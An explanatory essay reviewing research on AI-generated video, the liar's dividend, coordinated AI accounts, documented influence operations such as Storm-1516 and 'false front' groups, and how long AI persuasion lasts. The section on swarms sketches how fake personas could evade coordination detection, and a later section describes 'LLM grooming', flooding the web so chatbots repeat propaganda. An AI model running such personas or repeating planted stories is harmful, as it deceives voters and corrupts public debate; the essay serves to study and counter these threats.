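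People scrolling through a feed probably look less carefully than people who have been told to check for AI-generated video. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched 80 clips. Their gaze was much the same for real and generated footage, but when the researchers told them to look for AI, their eye movements changed and they gathered information more actively.

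The people who are worst at telling generated clips from filmed ones don't know they are bad at it. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter predicted they would get 59% right and got 45%. They placed themselves at the 59th percentile of American adults, but ranked around the 13th percentile in the sample. Participants who were too sure of their verdicts were also more willing to share clips they thought were filmed, and less willing to share clips they thought were generated. These are correlations, and participants had just answered a question about the clip's origin, which may have affected what they said about sharing it.

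How a clip is made changes the result a good deal. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 36 silent clips and found these rates of correct answers:

| Type of clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated from a still picture | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Real footage extended beyond its frame by AI | 49% |
| Generated from text alone, with Veo 3 | 43% |

Viewers mistook the Veo 3 clips for real footage more than half the time. But each method had only six clips, and the researchers used different models for different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On average, participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time, which counts against the researchers' conclusion that viewers leaned towards suspecting AI. Suspicion was strong only for real nature footage, which participants judged to be generated more than half the time.

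*FakeParts* (2025) reports a much higher accuracy, 75.3%, from 80 participants. They easily caught fakes with obvious changes of visual style, but had more trouble with small alterations inside real footage and with clips from the older Veo 2. Recognition rates therefore depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose. Xue and colleagues muted their clips, as did Sarfraz and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a voice would expose a fake or make it more convincing.

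### Believing a clip and being persuaded by it

A viewer can believe a video is real without being persuaded by it. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, a management scholar at MIT, gives the example of an advertisement for stain remover. A viewer may believe that the stain really came out and still not want to buy the product.

Rand's own experiments measured the two separately. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, used 72 real clips, 48 of them political advertisements and the rest popular videos about Covid-19. For each message, they randomly assigned their 7,609 American participants to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript, or see nothing. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread:

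| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video against text: belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Video against text: agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Text against nothing: agreement with the message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more likely to believe that an event had happened, but its effect on whether they agreed with the message was only about a third as large. Across all 72 messages, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

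On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented but plausible figure), video's advantage over text would be about 2 to 3 points. With the effect of the text included, watching a video would have an effect of about 5 to 8 points compared with seeing nothing. That is less than the roughly 10 points from a chat with a language model, but a short clip takes far less time.

The experiments may overstate video's advantage because they compared it with transcripts, which are dull to read, and a good article might persuade better. They may also understate video's influence, because participants had to pay attention. Rand points out that people scrolling through a feed might stop for a video but skip text. A small effect on each viewer could then add up to a large effect across the audience, which is Persily's concern about reach.

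All the clips in the study were authentic, so the result does not show that deepfakes hardly matter. In *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive*, Hendrix (2021) criticised news coverage for drawing that conclusion. The result is also hard to apply to fabricated scandals. One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders arguing for free public college, and believing that he said this gives people little reason to agree with him. But if a clip shows a politician admitting to theft, viewers who believe he said it need little else to think him guilty. Making a clip more believable could therefore do much more damage in a scandal than in a policy advertisement.

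In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfake videos of fabricated scandals involving Senator Elizabeth Warren, and compared them with the same kind of falsehood in text and audio. The video and the text each deceived 42% of participants, and the audio deceived 44%, according to Gaskell in *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the video worsened opinions of Warren about as much as other fake news or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

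This is the most relevant evidence on scandals, and it suggests that video adds little. But the researchers had made their deepfakes by 2021, and visible flaws, which better generators could remove, may have cancelled out the advantage in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found for authentic video. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) still describes evidence on the persuasiveness of deepfakes as scarce, so the older findings are a weak guide to what a current generator could do.

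### When real footage looks fake

When audiences know that video can be faked, a person caught on camera can claim that real footage is fake. Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the liar's dividend. The liar does not need to make any synthetic media to benefit from it.

Schiff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a false statement, attributed to the politician, that dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. Among participants who read about the scandal, these statements raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no response.

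Video was harder to dismiss. A reply stressing how difficult it has become to know what is true had no detectable effect in February 2021 or in November 2022. A reply blaming political opponents also had no detectable effect in 2021, but in 2022 it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Greater awareness of deepfakes may explain the change, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high, and recruited participants from a different website.

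In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a much larger effect with video. In a German online experiment in early 2024, they showed 182 people real footage of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the first politician's leadership ability at 4.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 among those who read the apology. For the second politician, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

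Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the lie with an apology. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, and may itself have lowered the ratings. Without a group that saw no reply, nobody can tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. The lie made participants more inclined to think the footage was manipulated, but in an exploratory analysis by Grohmann and colleagues, that suspicion accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. Most participants were also students judging foreign politicians they didn't know, which probably made the lie easier to believe.

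People sometimes doubt videos even when no one encourages them to. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers said that an unaltered video had been digitally altered. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama, including ones edited to remove the moment that reveals it is fake. They found no evidence that the deceptive versions misled people, but many viewers were left unsure whether the video was true, and those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less.

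There is much less evidence for a general collapse of trust. Neither Grohmann and colleagues nor Schiff and colleagues found that a single false claim of fakery lowered trust in the media, compared with an apology over video or with silence. All of these liar's dividend experiments predate Veo 3 and Sora 2. Claiming that a real video was fake rarely worked in 2021, but it may work better once viewers have repeatedly mistaken generated clips for real ones.

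### One false allegation in three formats

Suppose someone wants a town to believe, falsely, that its mayor took a bribe from a building firm. The simplest method is a written post that names the firm, the sum and the date. A post can include a lot of detail and is quick to read, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

A fabricated video, with the mayor's voice cloned, shows him in a parked car telling a friend about the money. It needs no trusted author, because viewers seem to have witnessed the admission themselves. It also adds emotion, since a laugh as he names the sum might anger people more than the sum itself. Wittenberg and colleagues found that up to half of video's small effect on attitudes came from something other than the information in the transcript, which gives a rough idea of how much such things could matter. The video is also riskier for its maker, because people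 who know the mayor may notice a wrong gesture, and he may be able to prove that he was somewhere else.

A fake newscast can make the accusation without showing the mayor. A presenter at a desk, under the logo of a local station, reports that the police have found the payment. The format lends the report the station's authority and suggests that professionals have already checked the evidence. The presenter may be wholly invented, so viewers have no real face to compare it with. But the station can deny the broadcast, and anyone who checks its website won't find the story.

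Based on the closest evidence, a study by Barari and colleagues, we would expect about as many people to fall for the confession as for the post. The study compares text, audio and video versions of a scandal, so it offers little evidence about what a borrowed logo adds. The experiments above also don't test what happens when someone sees all three versions in a week and takes each as confirmation of the others. In a good test, researchers would show the same allegation to randomly chosen groups, each in a different format, then ask separately whether the mayor said it, whether he took the money, and whether they would vote for him. They would ask again a month after his denial, because people who stop believing the video might still distrust the mayor.

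### A synthetic speaker who answers back

The strongest persuasion results come from text conversation. The videos that Chen and colleagues compared with chatbots were recordings, which could not reply. It is an open question whether a live synthetic speaker, with a face and voice that respond to the listener, would persuade better than typed text.

A synthetic speaker may persuade people more than text does. People may stay longer with a face than with a block of text, and a voice can make an opponent seem more reasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *The humanizing voice*, whose subtitle states that speech reveals "a more thoughtful mind in the midst of disagreement". A live speaker could also combine video's emotional effect with the ability to answer a particular person's objections.

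Speech is slow, however. One of the 294-word messages from the expert comparison would take about two minutes to say aloud at a typical 150 words a minute, and listeners can't skim it or go back to a figure they missed. Speaking at a polite pace would therefore impose much the same limits as those that eliminated the AI models' lead over coached debaters. If chatbots succeed because of the number of claims they make, a synthetic speaker has to gain at least as much persuasiveness from its face and voice as it loses by conveying less information.

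Small technical faults in generated media could also reduce viewers' goodwill. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, viewers gave an average liking rating of 3.83 when sound and picture were out of sync, compared with 4.23 for the unaltered video. Better generators should reduce such faults.

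## How coordinated AI accounts and influence operations work

A persuasive chat or a forged video has no effect until people see it, and a post from an account without followers reaches almost nobody. Influence operations often get round this by running many accounts that pose as unconnected people. AI could make such accounts much harder to recognise, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that large groups of them could fake public agreement. The operations investigators exposed in 2026 were cruder. People still ran them, using AI mainly to write and forge material and do office work, and most of their posts got little attention. The investigators haven't shown that any of it changed what people believe.

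### From botnets to swarms

On social media, a botnet is a set of automated accounts controlled by one operator. The operator writes a message and has hundreds of accounts post or like it on a fixed schedule. The platform's ranking software treats this activity as popularity and shows the message to more people. The accounts follow rigid scripts, so a real user who replies with a question usually gets no sensible answer.

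Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm by five features:

1. The accounts keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older operations had some of these features. The Russians who ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016 could invent personalities and answer questions, but each account took a person's workday to run. Botnets had many accounts but lacked that flexibility. The third and fourth features matter most because together they would give one operator both scale and flexibility.

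### How a swarm would work

Suppose an operator wants people in one region to believe, falsely, that a new water treatment plant is making children ill. The operator first needs accounts with a believable history. One might belong to a supposed father of two who has posted about football and school lunches for a year, and whose posts stay consistent with what he told his neighbours in March. When he mentions his daughter's stomach ache, nothing in his history looks political. Running a thousand accounts this consistently would take a large staff, but language models with stored notes could do it cheaply.

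The accounts also have to be in the right groups. Software can find the groups where worried parents talk by mapping who follows and answers whom. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to tailor their messages to each community's beliefs and slang. In the British experiments, tailoring messages to individuals added less than a point to the persuasive effect, so better wording may not be the main benefit of choosing a group. The accounts can also pose as members of the group, so a parent would hear the claim from what look like other parents.

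Platforms catch coordinated accounts mainly by looking for similarities that chance can't explain. If two unrelated people each post once a day at a random minute, the probability that they choose the same minute on five given days is

(1/1,440)⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

Real people keep similar hours and react to the same news, so the true odds are less extreme, but two accounts that match this closely almost certainly share a schedule. A language model can remove the obvious matches by giving each account its own vocabulary, spelling mistakes and posting hours. It can't remove every trace, because accounts with a common goal must eventually promote the same claim, and they can vary the wording only so far before it becomes a different claim.

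A swarm could also learn from reactions. Advertisers already show two versions of an advertisement to different people and keep the one that gets more clicks. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of such tests and spread the winners at machine speed. But tests need readers, and the supply of readers doesn't grow with the speed of the machine. A common rule of thumb gives the audience each version needs:

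views per version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average share of viewers who respond, and d is the difference the test should detect. To tell a response rate of 2% from one of 2.2%, each version needs about 82,000 views, so a million such tests would take around 160 billion views. Telling 2% from 4% takes only about 1,200 views per version. A swarm could therefore discard its worst messages quickly and then improve slowly. The tests would also measure replies and shares, and the messages that get the most of these may not be the ones that change beliefs. Similarly, the chats that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures.

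### One source counted as twenty

A parent who reads twenty complaints about the water will take them more seriously than one, and if twenty families noticed the problem separately, she should. Suppose a complaint is twice as likely to appear if the plant is making children ill as if it isn't, and she starts by putting the odds of illness at 1 to 1,000. After n independent complaints,

odds after reading = odds before × 2ⁿ

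One complaint raises the odds to 2 to 1,000. Twenty complaints multiply the odds by about a million, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour. If a single operator wrote all twenty, they provide no more evidence than one complaint, and the parent is nearly certain of something she should still think very unlikely. Even if she is somewhat suspicious and counts the twenty complaints as only ten, she still ends up at about even odds.

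People reading a parents' group don't calculate probabilities from the posts, so the example shows how large the mistake could be but gives little indication of how far real readers would go wrong. Some would ask a doctor or notice that their own children are fine.

Real people can lose their independence too, by copying one another. If their errors have a correlation of r, then n people provide about as much information as

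n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty people are worth about two. Schroeder and colleagues worry for this reason about the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many separate judgements, taken together, to beat an expert's. Once real parents start repeating the story about the water, the crowd's judgement stays worse even if the platform deletes every fake account.

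Apparent agreement can also affect people who don't treat it as evidence. Someone who thinks the water is safe may keep quiet to get along with the neighbours, which makes the false majority look even larger. Schroeder and colleagues state that citizens follow the norms of their peers more than they follow evidence. They also describe harassment by the same method, in which thousands of fake accounts abuse a journalist or politician in what looks like a spontaneous outcry, until the target withdraws from public life.

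### What is documented and what is projected

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented trends from projections. Among the documented trends, language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now take part in political debates.

The harms to democracy are projections. The paper describes them as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate posts and on whether platforms profit from fake engagement. The thousands of personas under one operator, the millions of tests and the slow reshaping of a community's language are also projections. The paper names no operation that has all five features of a swarm, and it often says that swarms "can" do something when the evidence supports only "could".

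It also gives reasons why the harm might stay limited. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on news outlets that answer for their mistakes. Platforms lose money if disgusted users leave, so they have some reason to act, though perhaps only enough to keep people scrolling. Exposing a swarm isn't a clear win for the defenders either, because some operators may be content if the public concludes that nobody online is real. (The defences that the paper proposes concentrate on detecting coordination and on stronger signals of identity.)

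### A video from Storm-1516

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for a group of Russian operators who stage fake videos and spread them through accounts with large followings. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) follows one video, which made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate:

1. On Tuesday 20 October, two weeks before the election, an account that was about a month old and had few followers posted two videos on X. Its profile gave a location in the United States, but X warned users that the account might be hiding where it really was.
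2. Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, identified them as bots.
3. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings put one of the videos into new posts. Researchers had seen all three spread the group's stories before.
4. Other accounts then reshared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.
5. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks such threats. By late Wednesday X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had taken down their posts.

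One of the large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships, but KPBS reports no evidence that anyone paid for this video. An account may not need Russian money to spread such a video. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that X prioritizes posts by users who pay for a blue check mark and shares advertising revenue with them whether or not their posts are true. An account may spread a sensational lie for money, out of conviction, or both.

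KPBS did not name the candidate, but the details fit two videos about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. According to Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht*, the research company Graphika attributed these videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence. In them, a man claiming to be Talarico's former student makes the accusation to the camera. Graphika pointed to unnatural facial movements and mismatches between picture and sound. NDTV's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation* describes another fake from the same period, a newscast attacking Sherrod Brown in Ohio. It used the name and photograph of a real former intern, who said every claim attributed to her was made up. After X removed the first posts, copies of the Talarico and Brown videos stayed online, some with hundreds of shares.

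The traced case involved only two videos and a few dozen posts at most before other users joined in. The views were considerable, but a view count doesn't show how many different people watched, how many of them could vote in that state, or how many believed what they saw, and nobody measured opinions. The method was close to the opposite of a swarm, because it used audiences that other people had already built.

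Linvill doubts that such videos convert anyone. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told KPBS. But he thinks the videos can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, suspects that videos released late in a campaign, like these, are meant to provoke anger and fear and so affect who votes. If she is right, a survey of opinions could miss the effect.

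### Deepfakes with a sponsor's name

American politicians used the same technology openly. In March, The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described an advertisement from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation. In it, a synthetic Talarico reads out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier and appears to admire them, murmuring "So true." The words "AI generated" appear in small type in a corner. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican in Georgia, went further and made up a statement for Senator Jon Ossoff, who seems to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

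These advertisements are deepfakes but not influence operations, since voters can find out who paid for them and why. They can still deceive viewers, because labeling a video as synthetic doesn't show which of the words are real. In the Talarico advertisement, most of the words were real.

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that, just before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 advertisements made with AI, most of them from Republican sponsors. Sponsors had spent over $187 million promoting them, an average of more than $600,000 each. In 2024, the total was about $50,000. Because this spending buys views directly, the sponsors didn't need bots or other people's audiences.

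There is much less evidence on whether the advertisements persuaded voters. In March, strategists told reporters that the advertisements seemed to work. After the election, CNA passed on a report that many of them had shown scenes too absurd to believe, and that voters may have found them manipulative. Both accounts are impressions, and neither article mentions a test, such as a campaign showing its advertisement in randomly chosen districts.

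### After the vote

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Talarico won in Texas. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but CNA reports that the efforts appeared minimal overall and that the expected surge around election day did not happen. Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that the agencies' classified assessment of the 2024 presidential election similarly found no evidence that any foreign power had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns.

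Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the videos about him had no effect, because his party did well across the country and he might have won by more without them. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, which has good reason to take Russian operations seriously, declined to quantify their effect. In Glavcom's *Стало відомо, як Росія намагалася вплинути на проміжні вибори у США*, its acting head says that an estimate would need data on reach, engagement and changes in how people voted, as well as a count of fake posts.

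The available figures mostly show that an influence operation can post a lot and still get little attention. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation, made more than 150,000 posts on X through over 50 fake accounts, with more than 1,000 bots to boost them. Steinfeld reports that some of the posts were meant to suggest that support for Israel was crumbling in both American parties and that the Democrats had turned away from Israel. According to Graphika, three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from their own circles.

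Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that about one post in nine showed signs of fake activity, and that Cyabra classed some 19,300 of 168,000 accounts as fake or coordinated. Real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If this means that their posts drew 99.8% of the views, and if one post in nine on X was also fake, the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as the average real one. Fake accounts were more prominent in replies. In Georgia, they wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor, and readers may mistake those replies for public opinion.

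Cyabra's examples also show that many fake accounts are still old-fashioned. One in Kansas, created no earlier than April, made nearly 11,000 posts, often at exactly the same time of day. An AI swarm would avoid such regularity. Investigators find careless operations most easily, so the absence of swarms from their reports is only moderate evidence that none were active.

Real people also spread rumours under their own names. Open Measures' *After the Vote* monitored thousands of accounts that promoted claims of fraud at polling stations on election day. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the decline, but it fits the Storm-1516 case, where the fake accounts also depended on people who already had an audience.

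### False fronts

AI developers, unlike platforms, can see what the operators ask for before they post anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes two groups of ChatGPT users the company had banned. One was Russian and ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The other was Iranian and invented seven Western journalists.

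The Russian operation hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, and much of the institute's published material was their own research rather than AI text (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings. But they mainly used it to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026).

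The Iranian group had ChatGPT revise opinion articles to suit a publication's rules and draft the emails offering them to editors. It also generated comments that looked like readers' reactions, in an attempt to fake consensus. Moise (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană* that the comments seem to have attracted little engagement and that the placed articles did much more to widen the audience. According to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not tie the group to Iran's government and thought it looked like a commercial firm working for hire.

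| | Russian operation | Iranian operation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Institute's reports, forged documents, scripts for fake audio | Almost 100 articles over 15 months, plus social media comments |
| Reach | Traditional media, and public comments by politicians in several countries | About a dozen small and medium outlets |
| OpenAI's impact rating, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Demonstrated change of opinion | None | None |

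OpenAI had never before given a 5 to an operation it disrupted. The rating rests on evidence that politicians responded in public, and in one case the operation contributed to a dispute between Ukraine and Poland. That is a political effect, but it doesn't show that the public came to believe anything new, since a forged document can cause a diplomatic quarrel if a few officials take it seriously.

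The operators' claims of success deserve little trust. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for even if they had played no part. People who run influence operations have to justify their budgets, so leaked or intercepted reports of their achievements will tend to be exaggerated.

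Other cases come somewhat closer to a swarm. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But they still wrote work reports for their superiors, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the software ran the campaign by itself.

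Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that the paper includes nine influence cases, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere, in which groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people and promoted the same political view. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of an operation.

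### Propaganda written by and for language models

A propagandist can use a language model to fill a website with articles. Schroeder and colleagues say such tools can expand output without making it less credible, citing a study of a propaganda site that adopted one (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). This would help a propagandist with a small staff. But as with video, people can find an article believable without being persuaded by it. Publishing more articles doesn't bring more readers either, as the fake accounts in the midterms showed.

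The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, but its pages are awkward to use and few people visit them. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the sites exist mainly for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies. The network's operators presumably hope that chatbots will absorb its stories and repeat them to users who have never heard of it. Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming.

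False stories could reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. Schroeder and colleagues describe the first, in which the articles enter the data used to train a new model and the model may learn the stories. Developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training, so copying an article across hundreds of sites may achieve less than it seems to. The second is live search. Many chatbots look things up before they answer, and one that finds a Pravda article may use it as a source the same day.

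A chatbot may repeat a Pravda story even if the flooding had no effect. On an obscure subject, such as an invented incident in a village that no reporter has visited, the network's article may be the only page that matches the question. The mistake would then come from the lack of reliable sources, and a single article might have done as much as three hundred copies. To test whether the number of copies matters, researchers could ask chatbots about false stories that reliable outlets have covered and about others that those outlets have ignored. If chatbots go wrong only on the ignored stories, more good reporting would help more than a list of banned sites. If they also go wrong on the covered ones, the number of copies is probably having an effect.

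The Pravda network's design and low traffic are evidence of its output and intention, but they don't show how many chatbot users have received its stories, let alone believed them. According to Glavcom, the network's activity fell temporarily after Ukrainian strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October, which may offer a partial test of how its stories reach chatbots. If chatbots with live search cited the network less often in those days, that would suggest a constant supply of new articles matters. Models trained on its older articles would have given the same answers as before.

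## From one changed mind to public opinion

A conversation that moves one listener by ten points hardly changes national opinion unless many people have it and stay persuaded. Most of the effect of a chat with an AI model fades within a year. Real campaigns face the same problem and win over very few voters in general elections. The main obstacle for a mass persuader today is getting people to listen. An assistant that most people already consult every day would remove that obstacle, but nobody has measured how much it could change public opinion.

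### A simple model

The arithmetic of mass persuasion fits in one line:

lasting average shift = share reached × immediate effect × share retained − effect of opposing messages

- The share reached is the fraction of the whole population that takes in the message. Someone who scrolls past a post doesn't count, even if the platform records a view.
- The immediate effect is the persuasive effect just after the conversation, in points, averaged over the people who had it.
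- The share retained is the effect at a later date divided by the immediate effect, so it depends on the date.
- The effect of opposing messages is the number of points by which rival persuaders move the population's average back.

Researchers have mostly studied the immediate effect of a message. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this focus is too narrow, because a message's impact also depends on how many people it reaches. Reach varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness does.

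The formula leaves out repetition. Someone who has fifty conversations may move further than someone who has one, or may stop listening. The formula also omits the friends whom a persuaded person then persuades, and the followers who change their views because a party leader or a newspaper did. It could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a persuader who wins over a few influential people.

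### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part in their expert comparison to a follow-up survey. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policy proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations:

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
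| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI models kept about 14% of their effect and human persuaders about 5%, but both later estimates are too uncertain to show that AI's influence fades more slowly. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any remaining effect on generosity from talking with Claude or a canvasser. They had not registered this follow-up in advance, but they reused the analysis they had registered for the main experiments.

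If participants had only been saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear, even the remaining 1.9 points would probably not have lasted for months.

Two other studies measured the effect after about a month. In the earlier British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had an older Claude model argue for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same case had about the same effect, which faded at about the same pace.

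If an effect kept losing 60% of its size every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The measured 14% is far higher, which suggests that opinions drift back quickly at first and then settle slightly away from where they started. But the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants, so the shape of the decline is uncertain.

### What one conversation does to a national average

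Suppose 2% of a population has one such conversation, these people respond as the paid participants did, and nobody argues back. The one-month row below uses the 39% retention figure from the earlier study.

| When | Remaining effect per listener | Average shift if 2% take part | Share of the population needed for a one-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12.9 | 0.26 | 8% |
| After one month | 5.0 | 0.10 | 20% |
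| After ten months | 1.9 | 0.04 | 53% |

Someone who wants to win a vote would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before it. Someone who wants a lasting change would have to talk to more than half the country to shift public opinion by one point. That estimate is rough. If the true ten-month effect were 3.3 points, the top of its interval, talking to 30% of the population would be enough, but if it were 0.4 points, even one conversation with every citizen would not be.

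Cheap labour is of limited help here. In the United States, 53% of adults is about 138 million people. Talking with each of them for 14 minutes would take about 32 million hours, or a year's work for about 16,000 people. Large governments already employ far more people than that. An AI model would save their wages and persuade better, but the 138 million adults would still have to agree to talk.

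### Why sceptics expect small effects

*Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends. Several social scientists who study media and campaigns think such fears are exaggerated, and cite three kinds of evidence.

The first concerns demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that false stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active people reads most of them, typically strong partisans or people who distrust institutions. These readers can already find as much as they want and have no more time to read it, so cheaper production adds little. Most people wouldn't see better fakes either, because they get their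 news from a few popular outlets. Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation outweighed reliable news. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they accept that the harm could be greater elsewhere.

Campaign experiments provide more direct evidence because they measure attempts to win real votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones, in which campaigns contacted voters by post, by phone, through advertisements or at the door. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, which they regard as practically zero. Their most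 optimistic estimate is one in 175. Contact much earlier often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day.

Kalla and Broockman think that voters have by then heard all the arguments they care to remember, and that the candidate's party settles most of what is still undecided. In their own experiments the message probably did reach voters, since canvassers delivered it face to face. Rival campaigns didn't cancel the effect by replying to the same voters, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had assigned to be contacted. Opposing messages therefore seem to have most of their effect beforehand, by leaving voters with little to learn. This shrinks the immediate effect of a new message, whereas the formula above only subtracts points afterwards.

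Campaigns are more persuasive when voters have no party label to go by. In ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 points. The British chat experiments also concerned policies, so they are better evidence about referendums than about how many people a chatbot could persuade to vote for another party.

A real influence operation also had little detectable effect on opinion. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined the Russian operation during the 2016 American election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April and again in late October, and collected the posts from every account these people followed. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of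 the potential views, and in the last month the typical user had none. The average user's feed that month contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The people with the most Russian posts in their feeds were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in opinions, polarisation or votes. Their study was observational, and they could see which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones the user read. For nearly all the measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out only changes larger than 0.2 standard deviations, so there might still have been a change of a few points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to damage trust in elections by convincing Americans that it had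 worked.

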